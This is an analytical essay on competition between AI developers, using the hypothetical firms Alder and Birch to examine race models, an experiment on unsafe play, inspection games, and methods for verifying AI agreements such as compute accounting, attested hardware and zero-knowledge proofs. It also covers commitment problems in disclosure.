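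Players in these models can't choose whether to disclose. The models compare a world where everyone knows both positions with one where neither player knows the other's, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future work. The models therefore don't show what happens when Birch discloses its position and Alder doesn't.

### How people behave when they can see who is ahead

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and included 338 in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that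 round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

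The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. There was almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). Participants had also chosen among gambles beforehand, and those with a taste for risk weren't significantly more likely to play Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and there people did choose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (The caption of one figure gives the opposite direction, but the paper's own regression estimates contradict it.)

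After these results, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. For a player who had played Safe in the previous round and was at an average position in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

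The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was behind raised their odds of playing Unsafe by about 34%. This was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). The pattern reversed among players who had just played Unsafe, who were more likely to do it again the further ahead they were. In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations, players who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant at the usual level. So it would be unwise to conclude from this experiment that players who are behind are generally more reckless.

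All participants could see both players' progress, risk and last move, so the experiment can't show whether hiding this information would have made them play more safely. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the usual worry about AI is that others would suffer too. The game lasted nine or ten rounds on average, and the players were members of the public, not executives.

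The copying still matters for disclosure because it is a response to a rival's conduct rather than its capability. In the formal models, a developer becomes less careful when it learns its rival is close, but players in the experiment were more likely to play Safe when they had just seen their opponent do so. If companies behave similarly, Alder might do better to show Birch its safety tests than its capability scores. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency and monitoring could stop unsafe play from spreading, but they didn't test either.

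### When only one laboratory slows down

Gan's model suggests that a developer that set an example of restraint would slow the race only partly. Three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow "only part of the way". Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every laboratory, though he notes that the rivals' response depends on how the market divides the prize.

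In Gan's model, laboratories hurry mainly because of the prize for arriving first. Delay gives researchers more time to learn how to make AI safe. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. A laboratory that cared only about earning its money sooner and about its own share of the danger would accept that delay for a reduction of just 0.75 points. The racing laboratories refuse it because they would fall behind the others.

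Gan expects the audits in the White House Accord to leave the pace unchanged because, although they may make each laboratory more careful, each would still gain as much as before from speeding up. In his main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if everyone races. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, lowers this to 53.6%, while having them all keep to a common pace lowers it to 4.1%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate of the real danger. Gan's conclusion depends on auditors being unable to delay anything. If a bad audit could hold up the next training run, audits would affect speed as well as safety.

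To keep to a common pace, each laboratory has to know what the others are doing. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance toward a safety threshold that rises over time, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This is consistent with the finding that secrecy can be safer, because knowing a rival's position can harm developers who can only race but help those who have agreed not to.

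### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Whether developers would keep such an agreement depends on whether Alder would race even if Birch held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or only out of fear that Birch will race, as in a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between normal development and accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risks. In the model, both countries choose at the same time, exactly one reaches artificial general intelligence first, and both have the same view of the benefits and dangers. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, the countries tend to accelerate, even though both could be better off if they held back together. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but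 cooperation becomes more stable.

Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite diagnosis by starting from the assumption, made by supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage. A rival with nuclear weapons would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The state could also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if it kept control, whoever ran the system could overturn the state's political order. A government that puts survival first would therefore prefer that nobody race.

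Much of this disagreement is about how large the prize is and how likely the winner is to survive the race. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to Alder. If Alder races while Birch holds back, it gets 15 unless there is a disaster, in which case it gets 0. At a 20% risk of disaster, racing is worth 12 on average, so Alder races and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, racing is worth 7.5, and Alder prefers restraint if it can trust Birch. Alder's preference switches at a risk of one third. With a prize of 100 instead of 15, it switches only at 90%.

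Alder and Birch may also disagree about the risk. If Alder puts it at 20% and Birch at 50%, Alder will race whatever Birch does, and Birch will race because it expects Alder to. Showing each other their capabilities wouldn't change this, but convincing evidence of the danger could, because it might persuade Alder that it too is better off with restraint. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about states, expecting them to keep accelerating until a shared understanding of the risks lets them coordinate.

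*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even this wouldn't be enough, because the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the players' decision to race. If Alder expects Birch to deploy a dangerous system anyway, it faces the same catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so only the prize affects its choice. The argument is strong when a disaster is about equally likely whatever Alder does, but much weaker if Alder can reduce the probability by waiting, or if Birch would wait too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

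The danger also depends on how people run the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when developers hurry, researchers have less time to work on safety at each level of capability, so they can expect to have made less progress when AI reaches the next one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A race may therefore make a disaster more likely and also hide the evidence that would persuade the participants to stop.

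Most of this debate is about states, and the case for a trust dilemma is weaker for companies. Birch won't bomb Alder's data centers, and Alder's executives may not regard a concentration of power in their own hands as a cost. A catastrophe would harm them too, but it would also harm billions of people whose losses don't appear in the company's accounts. So the race between companies is probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the race Katzke and Futerman describe, unless the people in charge believe the danger is high.

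### Would sharing internal models remove the motive to race?

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. A proposal called internal model transparency would require a developer that starts using a new model internally to let researchers at competing developers use it too. The aim is to slow the automation of AI research. Suppose Alder builds an excellent coding model and uses it to develop its next system faster. Today this helps Alder pull away from Birch. Under the proposal, Birch's researchers could use the same model, and Birch could spend its own money on something else, such as better scientific data. Alder would have less reason to build such a model first, and each developer would be tempted to let the other pay for it. Outside evaluators could also test the model earlier if they were given access.

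Gan finds that laboratories slow down when they all publish at once, which supports the general idea. They slow to the common pace because none can get ahead and each bears all the added danger from its own research when everyone's models advance together. But Gan warns that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Sharing a finished model reveals less than sharing the research behind it, so it would presumably remove less of the motive to race.

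The proposal could also speed up AI at first, because it would let trailing developers back into the race. More developers would then be close to the leader, and Armstrong and colleagues found that teams cut the most corners when they are close together. This closeness would be harmless only if sharing removed the prize for being first. Developers would still have a strong reason to build coding models because customers pay for them. If the rule covered only American companies, others could continue without it.

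An inspector would have less to check than under a limit on research, because they would only need to find out whether competitors can use the same models as a developer's own staff. But a developer could give competitors a weakened version or charge them a prohibitive price, and governments currently lack much of the expertise needed to find out what companies use internally. Alder would also give up its lead by joining, so the proposal would almost certainly need a law.

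## How can a claim be checked without exposing the secrets around it?

Rivals that agree to hold back need to check on each other, but a thorough check may expose the secrets that keep them competitive. How thorough the check must be depends on what a cheater could gain and lose.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose Alder has agreed to a slower pace and is thinking of training a larger model in secret. If nobody notices, it gains *g* compared with keeping the agreement. If Birch finds out, Alder loses *L*. When the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. This falls to zero or below, and Alder has no reason to cheat, when

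*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

Game theorists call this an inspection game. If *g* is 10 and *L* is 30, the threshold is 25%. Inspectors would meet it if they made unannounced visits in half of the cases and found half of the violations when they visited. If *L* is only 2, with *g* unchanged, the threshold is 83%.

Birch may also be tempted to quietly stop inspecting, because inspections cost money and find nothing as long as they deter Alder. Cheating would then benefit Alder again. Birch does better if it binds itself in advance to a set rate of surprise visits.

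A strong developer that nobody can punish has an *L* close to zero. Detection then only takes away what it hoped to gain, so cheating can still be worthwhile even with a 99% chance of detection. If it can keep part of the gain after Birch finds out, no amount of inspection will deter it. An arrangement without penalties has the same weakness whoever joins it. The White House Accord sets no consequences for a breach, so any *L* has to come from outside, for example from customers who leave or a rival that starts racing again. A laggard that resumes the race does little harm to a leader who is far ahead, so Birch may need to meet the 83% threshold to deter Alder, while Alder needs something closer to 25% to deter Birch.

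### The least inspection that convinces and the most that is safe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model two states, one of which may arm in secret while the other monitors it. They argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, because a state can always let in enough inspectors to prove its compliance. If inspectors learned nothing else, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never need to be perfect. But inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

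A deal therefore needs enough inspection to give the monitored state a good enough reason not to cheat, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, there is no deal. This is the transparency-security trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman trace through Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors and the arms talks of the Cold War.

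The range can be narrow, as a made-up example shows. Birch lets in Alder's inspectors, and its openness is the chance that they would detect cheating. With a *g* of 10 and an *L* of 30, openness must be at least 25%. Alder gets 6 from keeping the deal, but breaking it and using what its inspectors learned would be worth 20 times the openness. At an openness of 30% that also comes to 6, so Birch can't safely go higher. A deal is possible between 25% and 30%. If *L*, the penalty for cheating, drops from 30 to 20, the lower limit rises to 33% and no deal is possible. If Alder has enough idle data centers to get twice as much out of the same secrets, the upper limit falls to 15%, which also rules out a deal.

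In Coe and Vaynman's account, the lower limit rises when cheating can succeed quickly, when it brings a large advantage, or when the banned activity looks like a permitted one. Warships are easier to limit than cyberweapons. The upper limit depends on which other secrets are kept in the same place. Checking a ban on producing fissile material means visiting a few large plants, while checking a ban on turning it into weapons could mean visiting many military bases.

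AI training does badly on both counts. The same chips serve customers one week and train a new model the next, and the data center an inspector wants to see also holds the developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about states, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a military program, but a company's forbidden training run would look much like a permitted one.

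Some promises can be checked without inspectors. If Alder promises not to release a model, everyone can see whether it keeps its word. Coe and Vaynman use the term "closed deal" for an agreement like this, which each side can check from outside. A pledge to train new models more slowly is not a closed deal, because outsiders can't check it.

The limits also differ between a leader and a laggard. When Birch inspects Alder, the lower limit is high because Alder might finish a decisive model before Birch can react, and Birch can do little to punish it. Birch's inspectors may also know less about the newest methods and need more access to be equally sure. Those methods keep Alder ahead, so Alder can't safely show much of them, although Birch's lack of computing power limits how quickly it could use them.

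The lower limit is usually lower when Alder inspects Birch, because Birch would still have to close the gap after cheating, which gives Alder time to respond. The upper limit depends on what Birch knows that Alder doesn't. Alder probably knows most of Birch's methods already, but the one idea Birch hopes to overtake with would be worth more to Alder than to Birch. Birch can therefore perhaps let Alder count its chips, but not read its research notes.

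Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm. For unequal developers, this means that equal terms, though they sound fair, can prevent a deal that unequal terms would allow. Suppose Alder's inspection level has to be between 60% and 70% and Birch's between 25% and 40%. The ranges don't overlap, so no single level suits both.

### Publishing a fingerprint now and the document later

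Engineers want tools that let an inspector detect more while learning less about everything else. The simplest tool shows whether a document has changed since a given date. Alder runs the document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. When Alder later publishes the document, anyone can run the function again and compare the results, since even a tiny change to the document would produce a different string. Alder also adds random characters before hashing so that Birch can't work out the contents by guessing. Without them, if the document contained only "we have paused" or "we have not paused", Birch could hash both and see which one matched.

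*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) illustrates commitment with a game about a sealed envelope. The first player picks one of two options and seals her choice in the envelope. The second player then picks one too. The first player can now open the envelope or destroy it, and she wins only if she opens it and the choices differ. A cryptographic commitment can replace the envelope because it is *hiding*, meaning that the receiver can't work out the contents in any practical amount of time, and *binding*, meaning that the sender can't change them.

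The player who destroys her envelope loses. Alder needs a similar penalty for leaving a document unopened, because otherwise it could publish the fingerprints of ten forecasts and open only the one that came true. It could create that penalty by publishing a numbered list that gives each document's subject and opening date. Others would then take a document left unopened after its date as bad news, as customers do with a missing safety score.

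A fingerprint proves that the document existed on a given day and that nobody has altered it since. It leaks almost nothing, and any developer could use it today. But Alder can fingerprint a false document as easily as a true one, so the method works best for plans and predictions, such as a list of planned tests recorded this way before the developer knows the results.

### An intermediary that reports only a conclusion

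Someone has to look at the evidence to find out whether a document is true. A trusted intermediary can examine Alder's secrets and tell Birch only whether Alder passed. If the intermediary is a person, much depends on their contract, and they can't forget what they have seen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on agreements between states, describes a small computing cluster that could do the job instead. Both sides examine the cluster and can physically guard it. It processes models, data and code, and releases only a verdict.

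The inspector wants to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. The developer worries that the questions will reveal more than they should. Ten yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among 1,024, so an inspector who could ask anything might soon know exactly how Alder built its model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer approve the testing program in advance and make sure the program can run the model but can't freely read its weights. Limiting the number of tests would also help.

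Neither side has such a cluster yet, and Baker and colleagues list building one among the remaining tasks. Even a perfect cluster can test only the model that Alder puts into it.

### Accounting for computing power

A developer that claims to have slowed down is claiming that it has no better model hidden away. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, so an inspector can look for unaccounted-for computing power instead of the model itself.

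In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, developers declare which computing clusters they own and what they used them for. Power meters and other sensors then give an independent estimate of how much work the chips did. Suppose Birch owns 10,000 chips and the sensors show them busy for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If its declared jobs add up to only 270,000, it has to explain the other 30,000. The inspector also reruns a random sample of the jobs to see whether they produce the declared results.

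Someone must also search for clusters that Birch never declared. A cheater will choose the safest route, so the chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden cluster only 10% of the time, the overall chance is about 10%, below even the 25% threshold. Baker and colleagues would therefore also use whistleblower programs and staff interviews. These need little new technology, but they work only if somebody who knows about the cheating is unwilling or unable to hide it.

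A developer that declares what it owns reveals the size and location of its data centers. A full declaration of how it uses them would include its weights, data and code, so only a protected machine could safely read it. Even if the developer declared only totals, a rival could tell how hard it is working on its next model. The declarations also measure only computing power, so a developer that finds a more efficient training method can make faster progress while staying under an agreed limit.

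Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated physical inspection and rough power monitoring as usable now. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and he found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms.

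*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a classifier that uses the electric current flowing into chips to tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work. It was 97% accurate, even for families of models it had not been trained on. But if 3% of honest jobs set off an alarm, a developer with 1,000 jobs a week would cause 30 false alarms, and each would give its rival a reason to demand a closer look. The paper also tests a method that needs no examples of cheating, in which the inspector records what permitted work looks like and flags anything that differs. An operator could defeat it by secretly training a model while the inspector makes the recording.

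Another design would record the traffic that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that stores evidence of this traffic so that both sides can check it later. The device exists only as a schematic design, and it couldn't detect undeclared chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access, for instance by walking through the data centers. This makes verification possible sooner, but as Coe and Vaynman describe, inspectors with more access also see more secrets, so the methods that are ready now tend to expose the most. Relatedly, Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature.

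### Hardware that attests what it ran

Confidential computing is a feature of some chips that lets a developer prove which program it ran without showing anyone the data. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it loads only approved system software. It then runs an agreed program on encrypted data that not even the machine's owner can read, and signs the result with the key. Birch can check the signature and conclude that the agreed program, run on Alder's model, gave that result.

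Companies already sell this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in this way, with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its instructions. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy software.

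Training a frontier model is much harder to check this way. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the protected areas built into AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into similar protected areas on ordinary processors, and attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's timing and power use. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could hack the current versions for AI chips. A hacked chip might sign a false result or let the inspector steal the model.

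Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer. This is reasonable if Alder and Birch buy from the same supplier. But some developers, such as Google, design their own chips. If Alder did, Birch's evidence about Alder would come from hardware that Alder had designed.

### Proofs that reveal nothing beyond the claim

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without showing them why, and needs no trusted chip. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works for AI models. The developer first commits to its weights with a kind of fingerprint. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them, without revealing the numbers. The verifier sends random challenges that a cheater couldn't have prepared for, instead of checking the equations one by one. In one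 common method, the verifier can check a claim about the sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds, and a false sum has almost no chance of passing.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs to audit a finished model. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to its weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model on the texts, reports the score and proves that the score is correct.

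The standard score in this audit is based on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. For example, if a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually came next, its log-perplexity would be the average of −ln(1/2), −ln(1/4) and −ln(1/8), or about 1.39. The auditor can choose other measures, such as how the model responds to requests it should refuse.

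For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds to generate the proof and less than half a second to check it. They timed the main operations separately, so a complete proof would take longer, and frontier models are probably far larger. Their method also assumes that the auditor knows the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. The proof hides the weights, but the claim itself still reveals some information.

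The proof also doesn't show how Alder trained the model or whether Alder has a better one. It could support a claim that a certain model is good or safe enough, but a claim to have slowed down would still need the accounts of computing power.

Proving every step of training would show more, but it is far too slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving one month of training would take more than 80 years on the same hardware.

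A developer can prove a claim much faster by using a weaker proof that gives up some secrecy and some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method, which took milliseconds, with an earlier system that took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. But the new method shows the verifier some of the weights and intermediate results, and it replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with one about how far models' internal calculations differ.

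### How growing computing power erodes verification

A check that is good enough on the first day of an agreement may be too weak a year later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This is longer than the original lead because most of the follower's progress came from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower starts cheating after a year of honest pause, it needs only 8.61 months. After two years it needs 5.74, which leaves the leader less than half the original time to notice and respond, even though the gap between the countries has not changed.

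In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the race resumes. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught and the race resumes. In the inspection game, cheating therefore leaves it worse off on average if the chance of detection is above 0.7/2.2, or 32%. On the first day, inspectors have 12 months to reach that chance, so a search that would take 31 months on average to detect cheating is enough. After two years, they have less than six months and must search about twice as intensively.

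Eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause. In the example this happens when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, so the agreement is sustainable only through month 18.9. The date is sensitive to the terms:

| | Last month in which the agreement is sustainable |
|---|---|
| **Main example** | 18.9 |
| **Both also do the same verified safety research** | 25.5 |
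| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | never sustainable |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable. Gan's game stops applying at 31.8, because at that point the 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

Rivals of similar strength have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so the agreement can't begin unless monitoring costs less than it did originally; half the original cost is low enough. Companies that are a few months apart and have comparable data centers resemble this pair more than the one in the main example, so cheap monitoring may matter even more to them.

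Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. A 32% chance of detection deters only a cheater who weighs the odds, and one who cheats anyway escapes detection 68% of the time. The penalty is credible only if the leader would actually restart the race. When Gan uses the much higher risk of catastrophe from the scenario behind his model, the leader at first prefers to let the follower cheat, because racing is too dangerous. In that case, no inspection can deter cheating until safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

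The model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the information it reveals. As computing power grows, the minimum inspection needed rises, while the maximum that developers can safely allow probably falls, because a rival with more chips can more quickly exploit any secret it learns. Two developers might therefore have to end their agreement while they still have the resources for inspection, because the inspection they need would reveal too much.

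## Does the weaker side's openness depend on the stronger side's restraint?

However well the two sides design an inspection, Alder may learn something it could use against Birch. Alder can promise not to use it, but it would have to keep that promise after Birch has opened up, when Alder already has what it wanted.

### Why a promise may not outlast the disclosure

Suppose Alder will earn 70 and Birch 30 if each keeps its methods secret. Birch has a training method that Alder could use on a much larger scale, which would raise their joint earnings from 100 to 120. They agree that Birch will reveal the method and that Alder will leave Birch enough of the market to earn 40, so both would gain 10. But once Alder knows the method, it can compete without restraint, earn 110 and leave Birch with 10. Birch foresees this and keeps the method secret, so neither gains the extra 10.

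This is a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain why states fight even though some settlement would leave both better off than war. They may be unable to reach that settlement because one of them would later have a reason to break it. Neither side has to be malicious, and in Fearon's examples the states understand each other's motives perfectly but distrust each other because of their situation. Birch could likewise be right to refuse even if it found all of Alder's executives sincere, because their incentives could change later.

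Fearon's main example is a declining state that faces a rising one. The rising state wants to avoid being attacked now, so it would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can hold it to that promise. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it never expects an invasion. Birch similarly fears having to accept whatever terms Alder offers once Alder has the method.

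Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several of Fearon's cases have the same cause, a shift in power that is large and fast compared with what the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose that war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and that one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both states are patient, the other side prefers to fight now when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

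If war destroys 20% of the prize, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to make its rival better off attacking before the rise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states close to building superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk that a rival would attack first.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection matters less for disclosure, because a developer can keep its secret just by staying silent.

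Alder could also pay in advance. If it gives Birch 30 before seeing the method, Birch ends up with 40 and Alder with 80, even if Alder then competes as hard as it can. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the deal fails only when the rising side can't hand over enough today to cover what the other side expects to lose. A rich company can often afford such a payment, but Alder can't tell what the method is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it, Alder no longer needs to pay.

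Birch might instead reveal its knowledge in small pieces and stop if Alder misuses any of them. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military power. They never fight as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly. Even so, the state that makes the concessions ends up no better off than if it had fought, because its rival always demands just enough to leave it indifferent between the two. Bargaining can break down if a single piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, would shift power abruptly. Birch can release test results one at a time, but it may not be able to divide up the one idea that makes its method work.

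### How much does the future have to matter?

Alder has more reason to keep its word if Birch will have something new to reveal next year. Suppose the two meet repeatedly, and in each period each side can be open or exploit the other's openness. A side gets *R* per period when both are open, *T* when it exploits an open partner, and *P* when both are secretive. Let *T* be 5 and *R* be 3 for both sides. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth *δ* today. This weight, between 0 and 1, rises with a side's patience and the chance that the arrangement will still exist.

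Both follow a simple rule: stay open until the other side exploits, then be secretive forever. A side that keeps to openness gets

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

A side that exploits gets *T* once and *P* in every later period, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Openness is at least as good when *R* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δP*, or

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The threshold depends on how well a side would do without the arrangement:

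| | *P* | Lowest weight on the future that sustains openness |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch, which gets nothing without the arrangement** | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Alder, which does nearly as well without it** | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| **Alder, if it does just as well without it** | 3 | 1, which is out of reach |

If the weight reflects only the chance that the arrangement survives from one period to the next, a weight of 0.4 means the arrangement lasts less than two periods on average, and a weight of 0.8 means it lasts five.

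Suppose the weight is 0.6 for both. Birch would keep the agreement, but Alder would exploit it, so Birch doesn't open up. In this model, the weaker side's openness depends on the stronger side's restraint. When Alder does hold back, it does so out of self-interest. Secrecy would gain it 2 today but lose it 0.5 in every later period, and at a weight of 0.8 those later losses add up to exactly 2. "Stronger" means only that Alder can more easily do without the arrangement, so the developer with the best model might be the weaker side.

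An expected shift in power can prevent the arrangement from ever starting. Suppose the weight is 0.9, so that Alder would hold back at a *P* of 2.5, but both sides know that Alder's *P* will rise to 3 from the sixth period on. Alder will have no reason to hold back in the sixth period, so Birch will be secretive then. That leaves Alder with nothing to lose by exploiting in the fifth period, so Birch won't open up in the fifth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

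Birch could try to buy restraint. If it pays Alder 1 at the end of every period in which Alder has held back, openness is worth 4 to Alder and 2 to Birch. Even if Alder's *P* is 3, its threshold falls to 0.5, while Birch's rises to 0.6. Openness is possible again, but on worse terms for Birch. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that competing firms may be unable to compensate each other this way because the payment would be evidence of illegal collusion.

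The thresholds rest on several assumptions:

- **Birch notices exploitation immediately.** If it notices one period late, Alder gets 5 twice, and its threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.89.
- **Birch never forgives.** If it opens up again after four periods of secrecy, Alder loses less than 2 in total, so exploiting pays at any weight below 1.
- **Birch survives.** Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition doesn't help them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. A disclosure that lets Alder drive Birch out of business has the same effect.
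- **Payoffs stay the same and both sides know them.** Birch must also have something new to reveal in each period, or Alder loses nothing when Birch closes up.
- **Each developer acts as one person.** In a real company, a team under pressure might use Birch's data although its chief executive wants to keep the promise.

Even above the threshold, openness is only possible. If each side expects the other to be secretive, both will be.

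### Can a strong developer tie its own hands?

Alder can also make exploitation less rewarding. Schelling's essay, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, because paying more would leave the buyer worse off than not buying. Schelling was mostly interested in how people use such commitments to get better terms, but they can also support a promise. Suppose Alder deposits 2.5 with a third party and will forfeit it if it exploits Birch. Exploitation then earns 2.5 instead of 5, while restraint earns 3, so Alder keeps its word even if the two never meet again.

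Schelling noted that such contracts can fail because the third party may agree to cancel them. The third party earns nothing from the deposit unless Alder exploits Birch. Alder could therefore pay it 1 to cancel the contract and then exploit Birch, which would leave Alder with 4 and the third party with 1, so both would gain. Schelling suggested involving so many third parties that negotiating with them all costs too much, or using an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. Alder could also make the forfeit payable to Birch, which would have no reason to cancel the contract. Birch would then gain from accusing Alder falsely, so someone else would have to judge the accusation.

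Companies, unlike states, have courts that can force them to keep their word. Powell draws a comparison with two parties to a contract dispute who both prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit. Arbitration helps them only if the loser can't ignore the result. A confidentiality agreement that a court will enforce is therefore stronger than a promise between states, provided Birch can prove a breach.

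The main difficulty is proving that a promise was kept. Schelling noted that a side can stake its reputation on a promise only if others can see both the promise and the outcome. If Alder's next model uses an idea like Birch's, outsiders may be unable to tell whether Alder's engineers copied it or thought of it themselves. Alder can commit more convincingly to never receiving the information than to receiving it and not using it. For example, it could agree that only an outside evaluator will see the information. Self-binding therefore works best for promises about visible acts, such as releasing a model, and worst for promises about what engineers do with something they already know.

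### Can institutions restrain a winner?

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2001) asks why a state that has just won a major war would accept limits on its own power. In his account, the winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to build a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it won't dominate or abandon them. After 1945, the United States did this partly through institutions such as NATO. Ikenberry compares such institutions to a constitution, which limits what the winner of an election can do with its victory, so that the losers can accept defeat without risking everything.

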